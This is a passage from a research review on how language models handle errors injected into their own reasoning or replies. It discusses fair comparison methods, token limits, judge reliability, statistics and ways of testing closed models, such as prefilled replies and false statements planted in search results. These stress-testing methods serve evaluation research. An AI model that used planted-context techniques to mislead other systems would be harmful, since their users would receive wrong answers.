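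However, this is evidence about distraction more than about false claims. The pattern weakened as the irrelevant text got longer and disappeared when the model received all of it. The researchers don't report this pattern for reasoning that addresses the right question but contains a mistake. A larger model could therefore be more likely to follow an unrelated opening but also better at noticing that 12 × 8 isn't 92.

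Sinha and colleagues suggest that one reason size might not help is that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of their context, mistakes included. This could also explain why larger models stick with an irrelevant opening. To test this explanation, researchers would have to place the same errors in each position, with an unaltered control, for models of several sizes from one family, and none of these studies did all of that.

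### Requirements for a fair comparison

All the models should attempt the same problems. If each model attempts only the problems it has already solved, the strongest model gets the hardest set. Von Recum and colleagues avoided this by using only problems that all nine of their models had solved. But the weakest model then limits which problems can be used, and the common set may be too easy to show differences between the strong models. It helps to report how many problems the rule removed.

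Even a shared set of problems isn't equally difficult for every model. Suppose model A finishes 95% of the unaltered solutions correctly and model B finishes 70%. Errors may do B more harm because the problems are harder for it. A researcher could instead compare the models on problems that each solves 80% to 90% of the time, but these would mostly be different problems. The shared set is better for choosing a model for that kind of work, while matching difficulty is better for finding out whether errors persist more in one model when the problems are equally hard for both.

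Controlling for difficulty is especially important when comparing models on natural errors. A strong model makes most of its errors on hard topics, whereas a weak model also makes many on easy ones, so an error by the strong model is a clearer sign that the topic is hard. This alone could make the strong model's relative risk higher.

Each model also needs its own unaltered control, because models differ in how often they fail from a correct prefix. Aravindan and Kejriwal include such a control, as do Sinha and colleagues, who use a history without errors. Yang and colleagues compare injected reasoning with no injection, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from continuing another model's text. Correct reasoning of similar length from the same source would be a closer control. Tsui tests a wrong solution in two positions but doesn't test a correct one in either.

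Each kind of alteration should be tested on the same problems too. Aravindan and Kejriwal drew a separate set of 100 problems for each kind, and Ministral 3B's accuracy after the original solutions ranged from 78% to 99% across the sets. It is therefore safer to compare models on one kind of alteration than to compare different kinds.

Thinking budgets can change the result as well. Tsui limited replies to 1,024 tokens and then repeated the harder mathematics with 4,096:

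| Model | Limit in tokens | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 93.8% | 50.9% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,024 | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,096 | 36.6% | 25.7% | 30% |

With a higher limit on reply length, DeepSeek-V3 did better in both roles, but its blind spot grew. The lower limit had probably cut off many of its longer replies before they reached an answer. Using the same limit for every model can therefore be unfair to those that write longer replies, so it's better to report results at several limits.

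Matching the total number of tokens is not enough either. Sinha and colleagues took a vote among several short answers from Gemma 3 12B, which together used about as many tokens as its step-by-step reasoning. Voting helped a little, but step-by-step reasoning helped much more.

The models being compared should also pick tokens in the same way. In Chakrabarti's rerun of 32 prompts, Qwen3-4B had a higher relative risk than Qwen3-8B (2.14 against 1.66) when each model always took its most probable token, but a lower relative risk (1.57 against 1.80) at the usual temperature of 1. The sample is too small to show whether the setting or chance caused this reversal.

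Judge models need checking on the labels that the comparison uses. Tsui had three judges assess 238 replies, and all three agreed on 95.0%, but deciding whether a final answer matches the correct one is an easy task. Their agreement is weak evidence that judges are reliable on labels such as silent bypass, which depended heavily on the wording of Jia and Mu's prompt. A judge that is right 95% of the time could also create a difference of a few points between two models if its mistakes fall mainly on one of them, so people should check a sample from every model.

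Chakrabarti did not have people check the labels and relied partly on the labels' agreement with a marker calculated from the models' probabilities. The marker ranks text from a false claim above text from a true one 68% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This agreement is too weak to show that the labels are accurate.

Finally, the margins of error have to allow for repeated attempts at the same problem. If a researcher runs 8 continuations on each of 100 problems, the 800 results aren't independent, because a hard problem tends to produce several failures. With m continuations per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth roughly

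N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results, where N is the total. With ρ at 0.5, the 800 results are worth about 178. The usual remedy is to resample whole problems, keeping all the results for a problem together, and to recalculate the difference between the models each time. For long answers, Chakrabarti does something similar by resampling whole responses instead of pairs of claims.

Small samples make it hard to compare the best models. After a wrong sum, GPT-5.2 answered 92 of 100 problems correctly and Qwen3-235B answered 96. If the two sets of results are independent, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is nearly 7 points. The paper's asterisks for statistical significance don't help, since they mark a drop from 100% to 96% but not one from 96% to 61%.

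### Testing closed models

Most of these designs require the researcher to write part of the model's reply or read its reasoning, and companies often allow neither. Tsui could run the two-role test on only two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted a prefilled reply. On word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. On one-step questions such as 1 + 1, the figures were 99.7% and 42.7%, so even a strong model failed to correct most of the trivial errors in its own replies. Newer Claude models reject a prefilled final reply, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them in this form.

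Yang and colleagues wanted to test OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had no access to their thinking. They point out that outside text can still enter a model's thinking if the model searches the web or runs code while it thinks. A researcher could therefore plant a false statement in a search result, but the model might treat it as someone else's claim. The test would then be more like one that puts an error in the user's message than one that puts it in the model's own reasoning.

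If a closed model with hidden reasoning answers correctly after a planted error, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected the error, ignored it or solved the whole problem again. They also can't find the natural errors that the model made and repaired before answering.

Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of values that each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The longest list was 2,176 values for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could get a high score by rarely making mistakes or by catching the ones it makes, and we can't tell which from the final sum.

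Outsiders can still put an altered partial solution in the user's message and compare it with the original, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did. They can also write false answers into earlier turns if the company's software allows it. Both methods can measure how an error affects the final answer. Developers could do more with their own models because they can read the reasoning and inject errors into it.

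Tests of the best models also need harder problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were right at least 98% of the time even after a wrong sum in a grade-school solution, which left little room to detect a difference. A researcher would need about 760 problems per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 97% accuracy from 99%. On harder problems, errors could lower accuracy more, but models would also fail more often after unaltered solutions, which makes the control more important.

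The closed models these five studies tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all date from 2025 or earlier. None of the studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, so their rankings are weak evidence about the models people use now.
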